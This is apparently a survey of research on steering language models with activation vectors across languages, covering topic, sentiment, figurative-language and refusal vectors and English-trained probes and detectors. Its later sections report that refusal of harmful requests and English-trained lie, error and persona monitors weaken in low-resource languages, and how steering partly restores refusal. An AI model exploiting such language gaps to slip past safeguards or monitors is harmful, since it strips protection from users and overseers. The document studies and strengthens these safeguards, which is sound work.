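|v|² / (|v|² + |n|²)

If the noise is half as long as v, this gives 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is roughly the similarity that Schut and colleagues found between topic vectors from different languages. Noise alone could lower the similarity that much. Noise isn't the whole explanation, though, because adding the matching language vector made the topic vectors more similar. The 0.8 also doesn't show which language's vectors are noisier. Building the vectors from several hundred sentences per word and checking whether the English advantage shrinks would help answer that.

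English vectors might also be longer. Schut and colleagues used one weight for all topic vectors and don't describe rescaling them to a common length, so a longer vector would shift the model's activations more. Cosine similarity wouldn't reveal a difference in length because it measures only direction.

The language vector is another possible reason that English vectors do better. In the two-dimensional example, the "animals" vector was (3, 1) from English and (3, −1) from German, where a negative second number means German. If the researcher adds the same language vector, (0, −2), to both to get German output, the English total is (3, −1) and the German total is (3, −3). Both push equally hard towards animals, but the German total pushes three times as hard towards German, in text that is already German. That extra push could make the output collapse more often, in which case the English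 vector would do better even though the two topic components were identical.

Differences between prompts are a less plausible explanation, because the vectors from all five source languages were tested on the same prompts for any one output language. Some prompts are easier to steer than others, but this would mainly affect comparisons between output languages. Schut and colleagues also designed their prompts to be, to the best of their knowledge, equally steerable in every language.

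Another problem is that the success criterion counts single words. If the target is "dog", a sentence about a puppy fails, but one that mentions a dog in passing succeeds. Some target words, including "taxi" and "film", are also spelled the same in English and the output language (14 in Dutch and about as many in French). If an English vector makes the model put an English "taxi" into a Dutch sentence, it is counted the same as a Dutch "taxi". Mandarin is the cleanest test because it has no such overlap.

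Schut and colleagues controlled for the prompts and screened out collapsed text, but they did not control for the length or noisiness of the vectors or for the effect of the language vector. Their result is good evidence that English sentences are a practical source of topic vectors for these models, but weaker evidence about why. The logit lens results independently support their explanation, but they are only observational.

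### Sentiment in Spanish and Chinese

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler comparison and concluded that English vectors were about as effective as vectors built from the target language. They propose that a model represents different kinds of input, such as languages, code and images, in one shared space organised around its dominant language. If so, an English vector should also work on Spanish or Chinese text.

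They built each vector from a single pair of words: "Good" minus "Bad" in English, "Bueno" minus "Malo" in Spanish, and the equivalent pair in Chinese. They added it near the start of each text while Llama 3 continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese passages, then scored the continuations with an automatic sentiment classifier. Higher scores are more positive:

| Text | Intended push | Unsteered | Native vector | English vector |
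|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Negative | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Spanish | Positive | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | Negative | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Chinese | Positive | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

Schut and colleagues cite this work as showing that English does as well as the target language or slightly better. The Llama 3 results give little support for "slightly better". The native vector had the larger effect in the first three rows. In the fourth, it moved the score in the wrong direction, while the English vector had almost no effect. Every change is also smaller than the standard deviation of the steered scores across ten random seeds, so the two vectors performed similarly partly because neither had much effect.

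The effects on Llama 2 were larger but less consistent. The English vector lowered the sentiment of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish vector left it almost unchanged. On Chinese text, the Chinese vector raised sentiment from 0.223 to 0.359, while the English vector raised it only to 0.227. But the Chinese vector also badly damaged the text in at least some runs. Average perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from about 15 to 546.

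An English vector had a much clearer effect in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Given an expression such as "4=1+", Llama normally writes "3". Wu and colleagues took the difference between the model's representations of "three" and "two" in English phrases and added it at the plus sign. At the best strengths, the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1", in more than 90 per cent of cases. The English vector therefore changed a quantity that the model went on to calculate with, not just the next symbol. This shows that English vectors can work outside English text, but the experiment did not test vectors from other languages, so it does not show whether English ones work best there.

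### Figures of speech in six languages

A topic vector can succeed by making one word more likely, but style is harder to reduce to a word, since no single word makes a sentence ironic. Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, found that steering vectors could control the style of a model's answers across languages and also switch the language it answered in.

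*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. It covered idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm, whose wording often depends heavily on the language, in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. The four models tested were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct.

For most combinations of language and figure of speech, they took up to 500 figurative examples and an equal number of plain image captions, and subtracted the average activations for the captions from those for the figurative text. They rescaled every vector to the same length, which removes one of the possible English advantages in Schut and colleagues' experiment. In each model, they applied the vectors at one fixed layer and strength.

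Each test prompt was a plain caption to continue, with no instruction about style. One caption described a house with a plush chair and a view of the kitchen. Without steering, Qwen3-8B went on to describe natural light and sleek countertops. With a metaphor vector built from German, it wrote in English that the kitchen becomes "the heart of the home". A language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether each output contained the intended figure of speech. A human annotator checked 800 English and Chinese outputs and agreed with DeepSeek's judgement on 93.5 per cent of them.

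Each model had 102 cross-lingual comparisons. Idiom, metaphor and irony each had 30 pairs of source and target languages, and sarcasm had 12 because only four languages had suitable data. Across all 408 comparisons, steering raised the average rate of the intended figure of speech from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent. The rate rose significantly in 233 comparisons, fell significantly in 6 and did not change significantly in the other 169.

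Metaphor accounted for most of the improvement, with an average gain of 17.2 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. Steering also made the text less coherent. In Qwen3-8B, the judge rated 20.9 per cent of outputs mostly or wholly incoherent, up from 1.5 per cent without steering. That model's gain falls from 11.4 to 9.4 points if only outputs that have the right figure of speech and are at least partly coherent are counted.

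Steering vectors from other languages sometimes work better than native ones, which are built from the target language. For each model and target language, Liu and colleagues compared the native vectors' success rate with the average for vectors from the other languages. The vectors from other languages did better in 9 of the 24 cases, all with English, Spanish or German as the target. The native vectors did better in 14, including every Bengali and Italian case, and one case was a tie.

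### Good sources and responsive targets

In these experiments, a language can be a good source without being a responsive target, and vice versa. A good source is a language whose vectors work in other languages, and a responsive target is one in which vectors from other languages have a large effect.

A language can be much better as a source of steering vectors than as a target, or the reverse. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate of the intended figure by an average of 18.9 points in other languages, but vectors from other languages lowered it by 0.6 points in Bengali. German showed the opposite pattern, with an average gain of 6.7 points as a source and 19.4 as a target.

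Those averages include sarcasm, for which German and Spanish have no data. Restricting the comparison to the other three figures makes the languages more comparable. The table shows how much each language's vectors then raised the rate elsewhere, in percentage points:

| Source language | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
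| German | 6.7 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 15.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 17.1 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | 17.1 | 4.7 | 10.5 |

English was the weakest source language in two models, second weakest in a third and third best in Llama, where the differences were small. If English vectors were generally best for steering, English should be near the top of every column.

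The averages exaggerate some differences between source languages because each leaves out the source's own language. Bengali's average as a source excludes Bengali, the least responsive target, while German's excludes German, one of the most responsive. We can estimate the size of this effect for Qwen3-8B by assuming that all sources work equally well. The average gains by target are 20.4 for English, 19.4 for German, 14.0 for Spanish, 12.4 for Chinese, 11.8 for Italian and −0.7 for Bengali. Averaging the five targets that remain for each source gives 15.6 for Bengali and 11.6 for German, so Bengali would lead German by about 4 points even if the two were equally good sources. Its actual lead is 16 points, most of which this effect doesn't explain.

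Bengali's weakness as a target probably depends largely on how well each model writes Bengali. When Liu and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-8B for the figure of speech, it produced one 21 per cent of the time in Bengali and 66 per cent in German. Ministral produced one 61 per cent of the time in Bengali. Steering in Bengali also worked better on Ministral than on Qwen3-8B, with an average gain of 6 points across the three shared figures. A vector can't easily make a model write metaphors that it struggles to write on request. The automatic judge was also less accurate in Bengali than in most of the other languages, which makes the Bengali scores less reliable.

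It is less clear why Bengali is such a good source. One reason for caution is that the examples for different languages came from different collections. The Bengali irony examples are tweets and the plain ones are image captions, so a vector that separates them may capture the difference between tweets and captions as well as the difference between irony and literal meaning. Schut and colleagues' data are better matched, because they used the same target words and the same kind of sentence in every language.

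Liu and colleagues ran a small test that bears on this. They had a model write 50 pairs of sentences each in English and Chinese, with nearly the same meaning in each pair but only one sentence metaphorical. One pair was "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally." They built new metaphor vectors from these pairs and tried them on 100 captions per target language in Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage of outputs with a metaphor:

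| Target | Source | Unsteered | Vector from captions | Vector from matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 30 | 66 | 76 |
| English | Chinese | 30 | 84 | 83 |
| Chinese | English | 49 | 77 | 83 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 49 | 90 | 86 |

Among the original vectors, those built from Chinese beat those built from English by 18 points when tested in English and 13 when tested in Chinese. With the matched pairs, the lead shrank to 7 and 3 points, which could easily be chance with only 100 prompts. Much of the apparent difference between the two languages therefore seems to come from the examples used to build the vectors. The same could be true of the English advantage for topic words, though those examples were more alike to begin with.

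### What the languages' vectors share

If a Bengali vector can produce metaphors in German, the two languages' metaphor vectors presumably have something in common. To isolate it, Liu and colleagues split each language's vector into two parts. Suppose the target is English and v is its own vector for metaphor. They averaged the metaphor vectors from the other five languages and rescaled the result to length 1, giving m. They then removed from v whatever points along m:

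r = v − (v · m)m

The remainder, r, is at right angles to the other languages' average. For example, if m is (1, 0) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then v · m is 0.8 and r is (0, 0.6). Liu and colleagues also rescaled r to length 1, so in this example they would apply it as (0, 1), which is 1.67 times its strength within v. This prevents r's shorter length from putting it at a disadvantage in the test.

They steered with v, m and r separately. In Qwen3-8B, averaging over the available figures of speech, the percentage of outputs with the intended figure was:

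| Target language | Unsteered | Own vector | Mean of other languages | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Across the four models, the mean of the other languages' vectors matched or beat the target language's own vector in 15 of 24 cases. Removing the part of the target's vector that points in the same direction as the other languages' vectors made it less effective in all 24 cases. That shared part therefore accounts for much of the vector's effect.

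The English row matters most here because its mean vector was built from five languages other than English. That vector still beat the English one at producing English figures of speech in all four models. Averaging may explain part of the advantage, since five languages supply more examples than one and their individual quirks partly cancel out. But vectors from single foreign languages also beat the English vector on average in three of the four models, so averaging isn't the only reason.

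For Italian metaphor in Qwen3-8B, most of the Italian vector's effect came from outside the direction it shared with the other languages. The full Italian vector raised the rate by 55.8 points, the mean of the other languages' vectors raised it by 27.8, and the remainder of the Italian vector raised it by 48.0. The remainder may reflect something particular to Italian metaphor or to the collection that the Italian examples came from.

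The languages may also share something broader than any one figure of speech. Liu and colleagues built another set of mean vectors from the wrong figures, for example steering towards metaphor with vectors for idiom, irony and sarcasm. On English and Chinese prompts, these raised the rate of the intended figure by 6.7 points, compared with 9.2 for vectors from the right figure. Vectors from the right figure did better by about 5 points in the two Qwen models, but barely better in Llama and Ministral. Much of the effect may therefore be a general push away from plain, caption-like writing.

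These results don't rule out an English-centred space, because Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the shared direction lies closer to English words than to Bengali ones. Their experiments do show that a model's shared directions can be easier to find from examples in other languages, so a space can be English-centred without English being the best source of examples. The results are also compatible with Schut and colleagues' narrower claim about word choice. A topic vector has to bring out a particular noun or verb, and if the model selects such words in a form close to English, an English vector can promote them directly. English probably wouldn't have the same advantage for a metaphor vector, which has no particular word to bring out.

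Pooling examples from several languages looks like a better default than using English alone for a single vector meant to work in many languages, but it doesn't help every model. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* found that pooled vectors improved sentiment steering in low-resource languages such as Hausa for Gemma 3, but for Qwen3 they lowered success by more than 5 per cent.

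## Where steering weakens or breaks in other languages

A sentiment vector that Laurent and colleagues built from English words steered Gemma-3 successfully in 95.0 per cent of attempts in English, 54.6 per cent in Hausa and 25.6 per cent in Sundanese. The vector might be the wrong length for the languages where it succeeded less often, or the model might write those languages badly. Some other steering methods can fail before the vector is applied, because they rely on a classifier to choose the steering direction, and the classifier may not work in a new language even if the vector does.

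### Sentiment steering in 11 languages

Laurent and colleagues tested versions of Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B that had no instruction training. Each model continued 1,000 neutral prompts per language, such as "He turned on the computer", once steered towards pleasant text and once towards unpleasant text. The table shows the percentage of Gemma-3's continuations with the right sentiment, the right language and both. The last column is for a pooled vector built from word lists in all 11 languages.

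| Language | Right sentiment | Right language | Both | Both, pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 99.8 | 95.0 | 94.3 |
| Japanese | 89.3 | 88.6 | 80.2 | 76.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.8 | 97.6 | 62.3 | 66.8 |
| Basque | 56.0 | 96.0 | 54.7 | 60.7 |
| Hausa | 60.8 | 90.0 | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| Javanese | 62.5 | 66.0 | 37.8 | 37.9 |
| Sundanese | 56.8 | 50.3 | 25.6 | 27.2 |

Basque and Sundanese continuations had the right sentiment about equally often, but Sundanese scored much lower overall because half of its continuations were in another language. The results don't show how often Gemma-3 stays in Sundanese without steering, so steering may not be the cause. A small model could easily switch to Indonesian, a related language with far more text online.

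The sentiment scores are also less reliable in weaker languages. A native Javanese speaker agreed with the automatic judge on 78 per cent of 150 continuations, compared with 97 per cent agreement in English.

Even so, the vectors clearly have some effect in Hausa. The pooled vector produced the right sentiment in 66 of 100 continuations, compared with 17 when the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen coordinates in the same layers. For Qwen3 in Javanese, the corresponding figures were 27 and 12, but only 9 and 6 of those continuations were in Javanese, a difference that could be chance.

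Pooling improved Gemma-3's results by an average of 2.5 points in the four mid-resource languages and 2.0 points in the three low-resource ones, but worsened them by 1.2 points in the high-resource ones. The gains are small compared with the 40-point gap between Hausa and English. In the low-resource languages, pooling made no reliable difference to Qwen3 or Llama-3.2.

Qwen3's one large loss from pooling was in Chinese, where success fell from 53.4 per cent with the English-only vector to 48.0 per cent with the pooled one. Laurent and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 has distinctive representations for Chinese, which words from other languages dilute. But only the pooled vector included Chinese words, so distinctive Chinese representations should have given it the advantage.

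### The length of the vector

Laurent and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the length of the steering vectors. In Gemma-3, the pooled vector is about 5,000 long, while a sentiment vector built from Javanese words is only about 2,000. A Javanese text halfway between the pleasant and unpleasant averages is about 1,000 from the pleasant one, so adding the pooled vector at full strength would move it about 4,000 past that average, to a point unlike anything the model normally computes from Javanese.

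Steering at high strengths seems to disrupt text generation in other languages. With the English vector at full strength, Llama-3.2 continued a Javanese sentence about sending a text message with a long run of "I. Not. I. Not." English vectors often caused such breakdowns outside English from a strength of 0.75, so the researchers used them at 0.5.

But the comparison of 5,000 with 2,000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added only selected coordinates of the vector, and the length of that part peaks at around 500. To judge whether 500 is too much for Javanese, we would need the length of the Javanese vector in those same coordinates, which they don't report.

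The figure of 2,000 is the distance between the average Javanese activations for pleasant and unpleasant words, not the length of the activations themselves. How much a steering vector disturbs the model also depends on the length of the activation it is added to, which could be much larger than 2,000.

The Javanese vector may also be short because the model fails to recognise the sentiment of many words in the Javanese list. The word lists are machine translations from English and keep the English ratings. If the model recognised the sentiment of only 40 per cent of the Javanese words, and the rest were equally likely to register as positive or negative, the difference between the averages would shrink to 40 per cent of its full length, from 5,000 to 2,000. The short vector would then result from the model's poor Javanese or from poor translations, and shortening the English vector wouldn't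 fix either problem.

Laurent and colleagues tested the effect of length directly in Hausa:

| Vector used on Hausa prompts in Gemma-3 | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 54.6 |
| English, at the pooled vector's length and strength | 56.1 |
| The same, in the pooled vector's layers and coordinates | 56.5 |
| Pooled | 58.9 |

Changing the length and strength accounts for 1.5 of the 4.3 points that pooling gained. The remaining differences in success were not statistically significant, although the pooled vector got the sentiment right significantly more often than either rescaled one. The researchers chose strengths once per model, not for each language, so the test doesn't show how well the English vector could do at the best length for Hausa. They also didn't steer with the Javanese vector they had measured, so it is unclear whether a native vector would have worked better.

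Differences in direction might matter too. The English and Javanese vectors in Gemma-3 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but this compares the whole vectors and gives almost no information about the coordinates that the researchers changed. The whole vectors can have norms above 10,000, and a part with a norm of 500 contributes only about 0.25% of the squared norm of a vector that size.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed vectors for a different trait, the assistant persona, in 31 languages, using machine-translated prompts. For each language, they averaged Qwen3-32B's activations when it answered questions as itself and subtracted the average when it played a role, such as an alien or a soldier. The vectors were shorter in languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.90 between length and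 share). The trend remained after they divided each vector's length by the average length of that language's activations, so smaller activations don't explain it.

The directions also differed much more than the sentiment vectors did. Cosine similarity to the English vector ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of this, because two independent Swahili vectors had a similarity of 0.886 and two English ones 0.969. We can correct for that much noise by dividing by the geometric mean of the two figures:

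0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969) ≈ 0.41

Rescaling the English vector could not make it match the Swahili one, since most of it points in other directions.

### When a probe chooses which way to steer

The sentiment researchers knew in advance which direction to steer. That isn't possible in the experiment in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026), where the right direction depends on the correct answer. Models were asked whether syllogisms were valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, "all flowers are plants; no blossoms are plants; therefore some blossoms are not flowers" is valid even though its second premise is false. Models often judge such arguments by how believable the conclusion is.

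To correct this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that sorts arguments into valid and invalid using the model's activations. They also averaged the activations for arguments that the model had judged correctly, which gave one average for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. For each new argument, the probe's output determines which average, C, the method uses:

h becomes h + α(C − h)

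Everything came from English text. The researchers then tested the method in English and nine other languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. These are the averages for the nine, in per cent, where guessing would give 50:

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Probe accuracy | Steered accuracy when the probe is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
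| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.27 | 83.43 | 87.08 | 98.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.35 | 82.30 | 91.67 | 97.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.12 | 71.62 | 80.62 | 96.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.62 | 77.00 | 82.66 | 100.00 |

Mistral gained the least because the probe was less accurate outside English, as the last two columns show. Its accuracy fell from 93.20 per cent in English to 80.62 per cent in the other languages, and a wrong classification sends the steering the wrong way. When the probe classified an argument correctly, steering towards the English average almost always produced the right answer in those languages. Steering lowered Mistral's accuracy in two languages, from 61.47 to 57.23 per cent in Bengali and from 58.58 to 49.61 per cent in Telugu, where it did no better than guessing.

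A vector can carry over where a probe doesn't because a probe also needs a threshold. A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and classifies the argument as valid if the result is above zero. Suppose that writing the argument in Telugu adds a fixed vector l to the activation. The score becomes:

w · (h + l) + b = (w · h + b) + w · l

Every score moves by the same amount, w · l. If valid arguments score about +1 in English and invalid ones about −1, a shift of +3 gives +4 and +2, and the probe classifies them all as valid. The gap between valid and invalid is still 2, so a vector pointing from one group to the other would be as useful as before. Maraia and colleagues didn't test whether such a shift occurs in Mistral, but it would fit their results.

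Two other, more complex methods train a neural network to strip an argument of its content. The network learns from English examples to turn the activation for "all flowers are plants" into the activation for "all X are Y". With one of these networks, Mistral answered correctly 92 per cent of the time in English and 48 per cent in the other languages, counting only arguments that the probe classified correctly. With a linear map trained for the same purpose, the figures were 82 and 76 per cent. The networks had apparently fitted details of the English activations that don't exist in other languages and that the linear map was too simple to fit.

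In Llama, the same network reached only 47 per cent in English, and the linear map reached 55 per cent. Neither had learned a useful transformation, so their poor results in other languages aren't failures of transfer.

### Better reasoning or a repeated verdict

The researchers set α to 1 for the simpler method. The formula then reduces to:

h + (C − h) = C

One of two fixed vectors replaces the original activation h. This removes everything h contained about the particular argument except the probe's classification of it as valid or invalid, so the model might be doing little more than repeating that classification.

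The accuracy figures support this. A model that always followed the probe would be exactly as accurate as the probe. In English, Qwen's probe was right 97.34 per cent of the time and the steered model 97.30 per cent. The steered model was right whenever the probe was, so it must have been wrong on practically every argument the probe misclassified. Without steering, Qwen gets 78 per cent of English arguments right, so if the steered model were still reasoning about the arguments, we would expect it to get at least some of the misclassified ones right.

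The other models' figures are less consistent. Llama's accuracy in other languages was 77.00 per cent, but it should have been at least 82.66 per cent if its probe was right that often and the model always answered correctly when the probe was right. This may be because the accuracy measure gives equal weight to four kinds of argument, regardless of how many there are of each. But in all four models, both in English and on average across the other languages, the steered model was no more accurate than the probe. Someone who only wanted the verdict could therefore take it from the probe and ignore the model's answer.

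Qwen's activations contained enough information to classify 97 per cent of the English arguments correctly, but the model didn't fully use it without steering. Some of that information may be shallow, because the dataset uses only 24 logical forms. When the researchers reworded the English arguments but kept their forms, Qwen's steered accuracy fell from 97.30 to 88.65 per cent. A harder test would use new logical forms. Another would supply the wrong label on purpose and check whether the model ever gives a different answer.

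The method did little harm to ordinary text, raising perplexity on non-English Wikipedia articles by about 2 per cent, whichever of the two averages the researchers used. Replacing every token's vector would probably have done far more damage, so the replacement seems to affect only a small part of the text, such as the last token.

### Other classifiers trained in English

Probes also lose accuracy across languages when researchers use them only to monitor a model. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, trained small networks to detect wrong answers from a model's internal state at the first token of the answer. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their score is the chance that the detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 50 is guessing. On questions about capitals, the average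 scores were roughly:

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74 | 62 | 72 |
| Hindi | 70 | 54 | 68 |
| Bengali | 71 | 56 | 71 |
| Urdu | 70 | 52 | 67 |

The models answered far worse in Urdu than in English, yet a detector trained on Urdu still worked fairly well. The models' internal states therefore contain a usable sign of error in Urdu, which the English-trained detector mostly misses. Training on all five languages, including the test language, recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

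Adjusting the threshold might not be enough, because this score depends only on how the detector ranks answers. A fixed shift wouldn't change a linear probe's ranking, but these detectors aren't linear, so a shift could still be part of the problem.

Two other results are more encouraging. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies about capital cities in Qwen2.5-1.5B perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that English-trained probes for grammatical correctness partly transferred to languages including Swedish, Russian and Japanese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

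The amount of text online in those target languages can't fully explain the result, because German also has plenty and the English-trained error detectors lost 12 points there. The task probably matters too, since a lie that the researchers ask for may leave a clearer trace than a mistake. Perfect ranking in *Rift* also doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen in English would work in Russian.

Yoo and colleagues found that a threshold derived from English text didn't carry over to other languages. The threshold is used in activation capping, which sets a minimum for how far an activation lies in the assistant direction and raises any activation that falls below it. In Qwen3-32B, the average activation for ordinary answers was above this minimum in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The safeguard would therefore alter a typical answer in each of those languages, though not in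 English, and the change would be largest in the languages with the least text.

### Distance and weak languages

A vector might work less well the more the target language differs from the source. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) tested this with subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, using XGLM-1.7B, an older model chosen for its language coverage. For each language, Rahbar trained a probe to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones, then applied it to the other 16. Accuracy fell as the grammatical distance between the languages grew (correlation −0.66).

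But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, which are four of the five languages furthest from the rest, the probes did no better than guessing even in their own language. Without these four, the correlation weakens to −0.47, and there are too few data to estimate its size precisely. Removing the most distant languages would weaken the correlation even if their probes worked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of bad probes.

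Rahbar also steered the model with the probes' directions and measured how much more it then preferred the correct sentence. Compared with a random direction of the same size, a language's own direction multiplied the odds of the correct sentence over the incorrect one by about 500 on average, while a direction from another language multiplied them by only about 17. Steering across languages still worked on average for every source language, including the four with failed probes.

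The effect seemed to decline slightly with distance between languages (a correlation of −0.22). Each language appears in 32 of the 272 ordered pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. When Rahbar accounted for this by shuffling the languages instead of the pairs, the probability of a trend this strong arising by chance was 0.155, compared with 0.0006 if the pairs are treated as independent. With only 17 languages, the test could have missed a modest effect of distance.

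An earlier paper, *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues, 2025), reports that steering vectors transfer better between languages with similar representations. Working mainly with Llama 2 and Aya 23, the researchers learned a vector for each language that moves the model's activations for text in that language towards those for the same text in English. However, all six transfers they show are between languages they picked for their similarity, such as Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese, so the results are little evidence about distant languages.

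How closely languages are related may matter more for vectors that represent a language, like these, than for vectors that represent a trait. The vectors in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* also represent languages, and they transferred between related languages.

The amount of text in a language is a better guide to how closely its assistant vector matches the English one. Similarity to the English vector averaged 0.85 for languages that make up more than 1 per cent of Common Crawl and 0.58 for those that make up less than 0.1 per cent. Yoo and colleagues found that linguistic closeness to English didn't explain the difference. Their results for Gemma 2 27B were similar, but the correlation between amount of text and similarity was weaker in Llama 3.3 70B.

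Chinese is an exception. It has a large share of Common Crawl, but its assistant vector has a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one and is the longest of the 31. Laurent and colleagues also found that Chinese gave the longest sentiment vectors in Qwen3. Qwen's Chinese developer probably trained the model on a larger share of Chinese text than the web contains. Extensive training in a language may therefore strengthen a trait's representation in that language and make it less like the English one.

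A language with little text isn't necessarily hard to steer, either. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) describes steering Gemma-2-9B on school maths problems with features chosen separately for each target language. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 81.2 per cent in Bengali, which had responded poorly to figurative steering, but only from 74.4 to 75.6 per cent in Telugu. Features chosen for one low-resource language helped only partly in others.

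### Choosing settings for each language

The same steering strength can be a larger push in one language than in another, relative to the activations. If activations have an average length of 100 in English and 60 in Swahili, a push of 30 is 30 per cent of the average in English and 50 per cent in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues avoided this by setting the push as a fraction of the average activation length in each language. Liu and colleagues also scaled their vectors to activation length, but used one reference length for each layer.

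Relative scaling makes strengths comparable, but the best one still has to be found by testing. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), the average gain on a test of whether one sentence follows from another peaked at a strength of about 0.2. On a test of recognising paraphrases, the average gain was still rising at 1.0, the highest strength tried. Languages also differed, and the gain for Chinese peaked at 0.9 on the paraphrase test.

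The best layers to steer also vary by language and model. English sentiment vectors in Gemma-3 worked best when applied at all layers for the high-resource languages and Indonesian, but at only half the layers for the other six. Laurent and colleagues chose these settings using the same results they reported, so all their success rates are probably slightly too high. Mahmoud and colleagues found that early layers worked best in Aya 23, while in Llama 2 the weaker languages gained most from steering at early and middle layers.

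A random vector is also worth testing in each language. In Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that random vectors raised the rate of figurative language in English from 10.2 to 13.8 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for the real vectors. In Bengali, random vectors lowered it from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent. An English baseline would therefore be misleading for measuring the effect of a Bengali vector.

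The first check for a probe is whether one trained on the target language works in that language. If it does, and the English probe ranks target-language examples well but puts too many on one side of its threshold, a new threshold may be enough. Subtracting each language's average activation before applying the probe would also remove a fixed shift, and requires no labelled examples. If the ranking is poor, the probe needs training examples from the target language, as the error detectors did.

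## Steering refusal of harmful requests across languages

Refusal is the main practical test of whether control over a model transfers between languages. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and other harms, but most of that training is in English and a few other well-resourced languages. Models often refuse less reliably in other languages, which leaves speakers of those languages less protected.

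*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports refusal rates for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9 per cent in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They refused about 10 per cent of harmless requests in those six languages.

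Not every model has this gap. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) tested 61 configurations of closed commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The steering experiments below all use open-weight models.

Researchers usually build a refusal vector from a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that this direction is largely the same across languages where a model already refuses reliably. The harder test is whether an English vector can produce refusals in languages where the model rarely refuses.

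### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 in the earlier work, so Ivanova translated the same harmful and harmless requests into three more low-resource languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered before and after Ivanova added the English refusal vector, along with a score for how well the model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

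| Language | Answered before | Answered after | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 62 | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 41 | 0.046 |

The separation measure is the silhouette score. For each request, it takes the average distance a to others of the same kind and the average distance b to those of the other kind, and computes:

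(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 means they overlap. If harmful Bashkir requests are 10 units from harmless ones on average, a score of 0.046 means they are about 9.5 units from each other, so the two kinds are almost completely mixed. With the same 10-unit distance to harmless requests, harmful English requests would be about 6.4 units from each other.

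The English vector prevented 96 per cent of the harmful answers in Belarusian and about 53 per cent in both Bashkir and Tajik. Measured in percentage points, the reduction was about twice as large in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model gave far more harmful answers without the vector. The vector clearly works in these two languages, but the model still answers about four in ten harmful requests.

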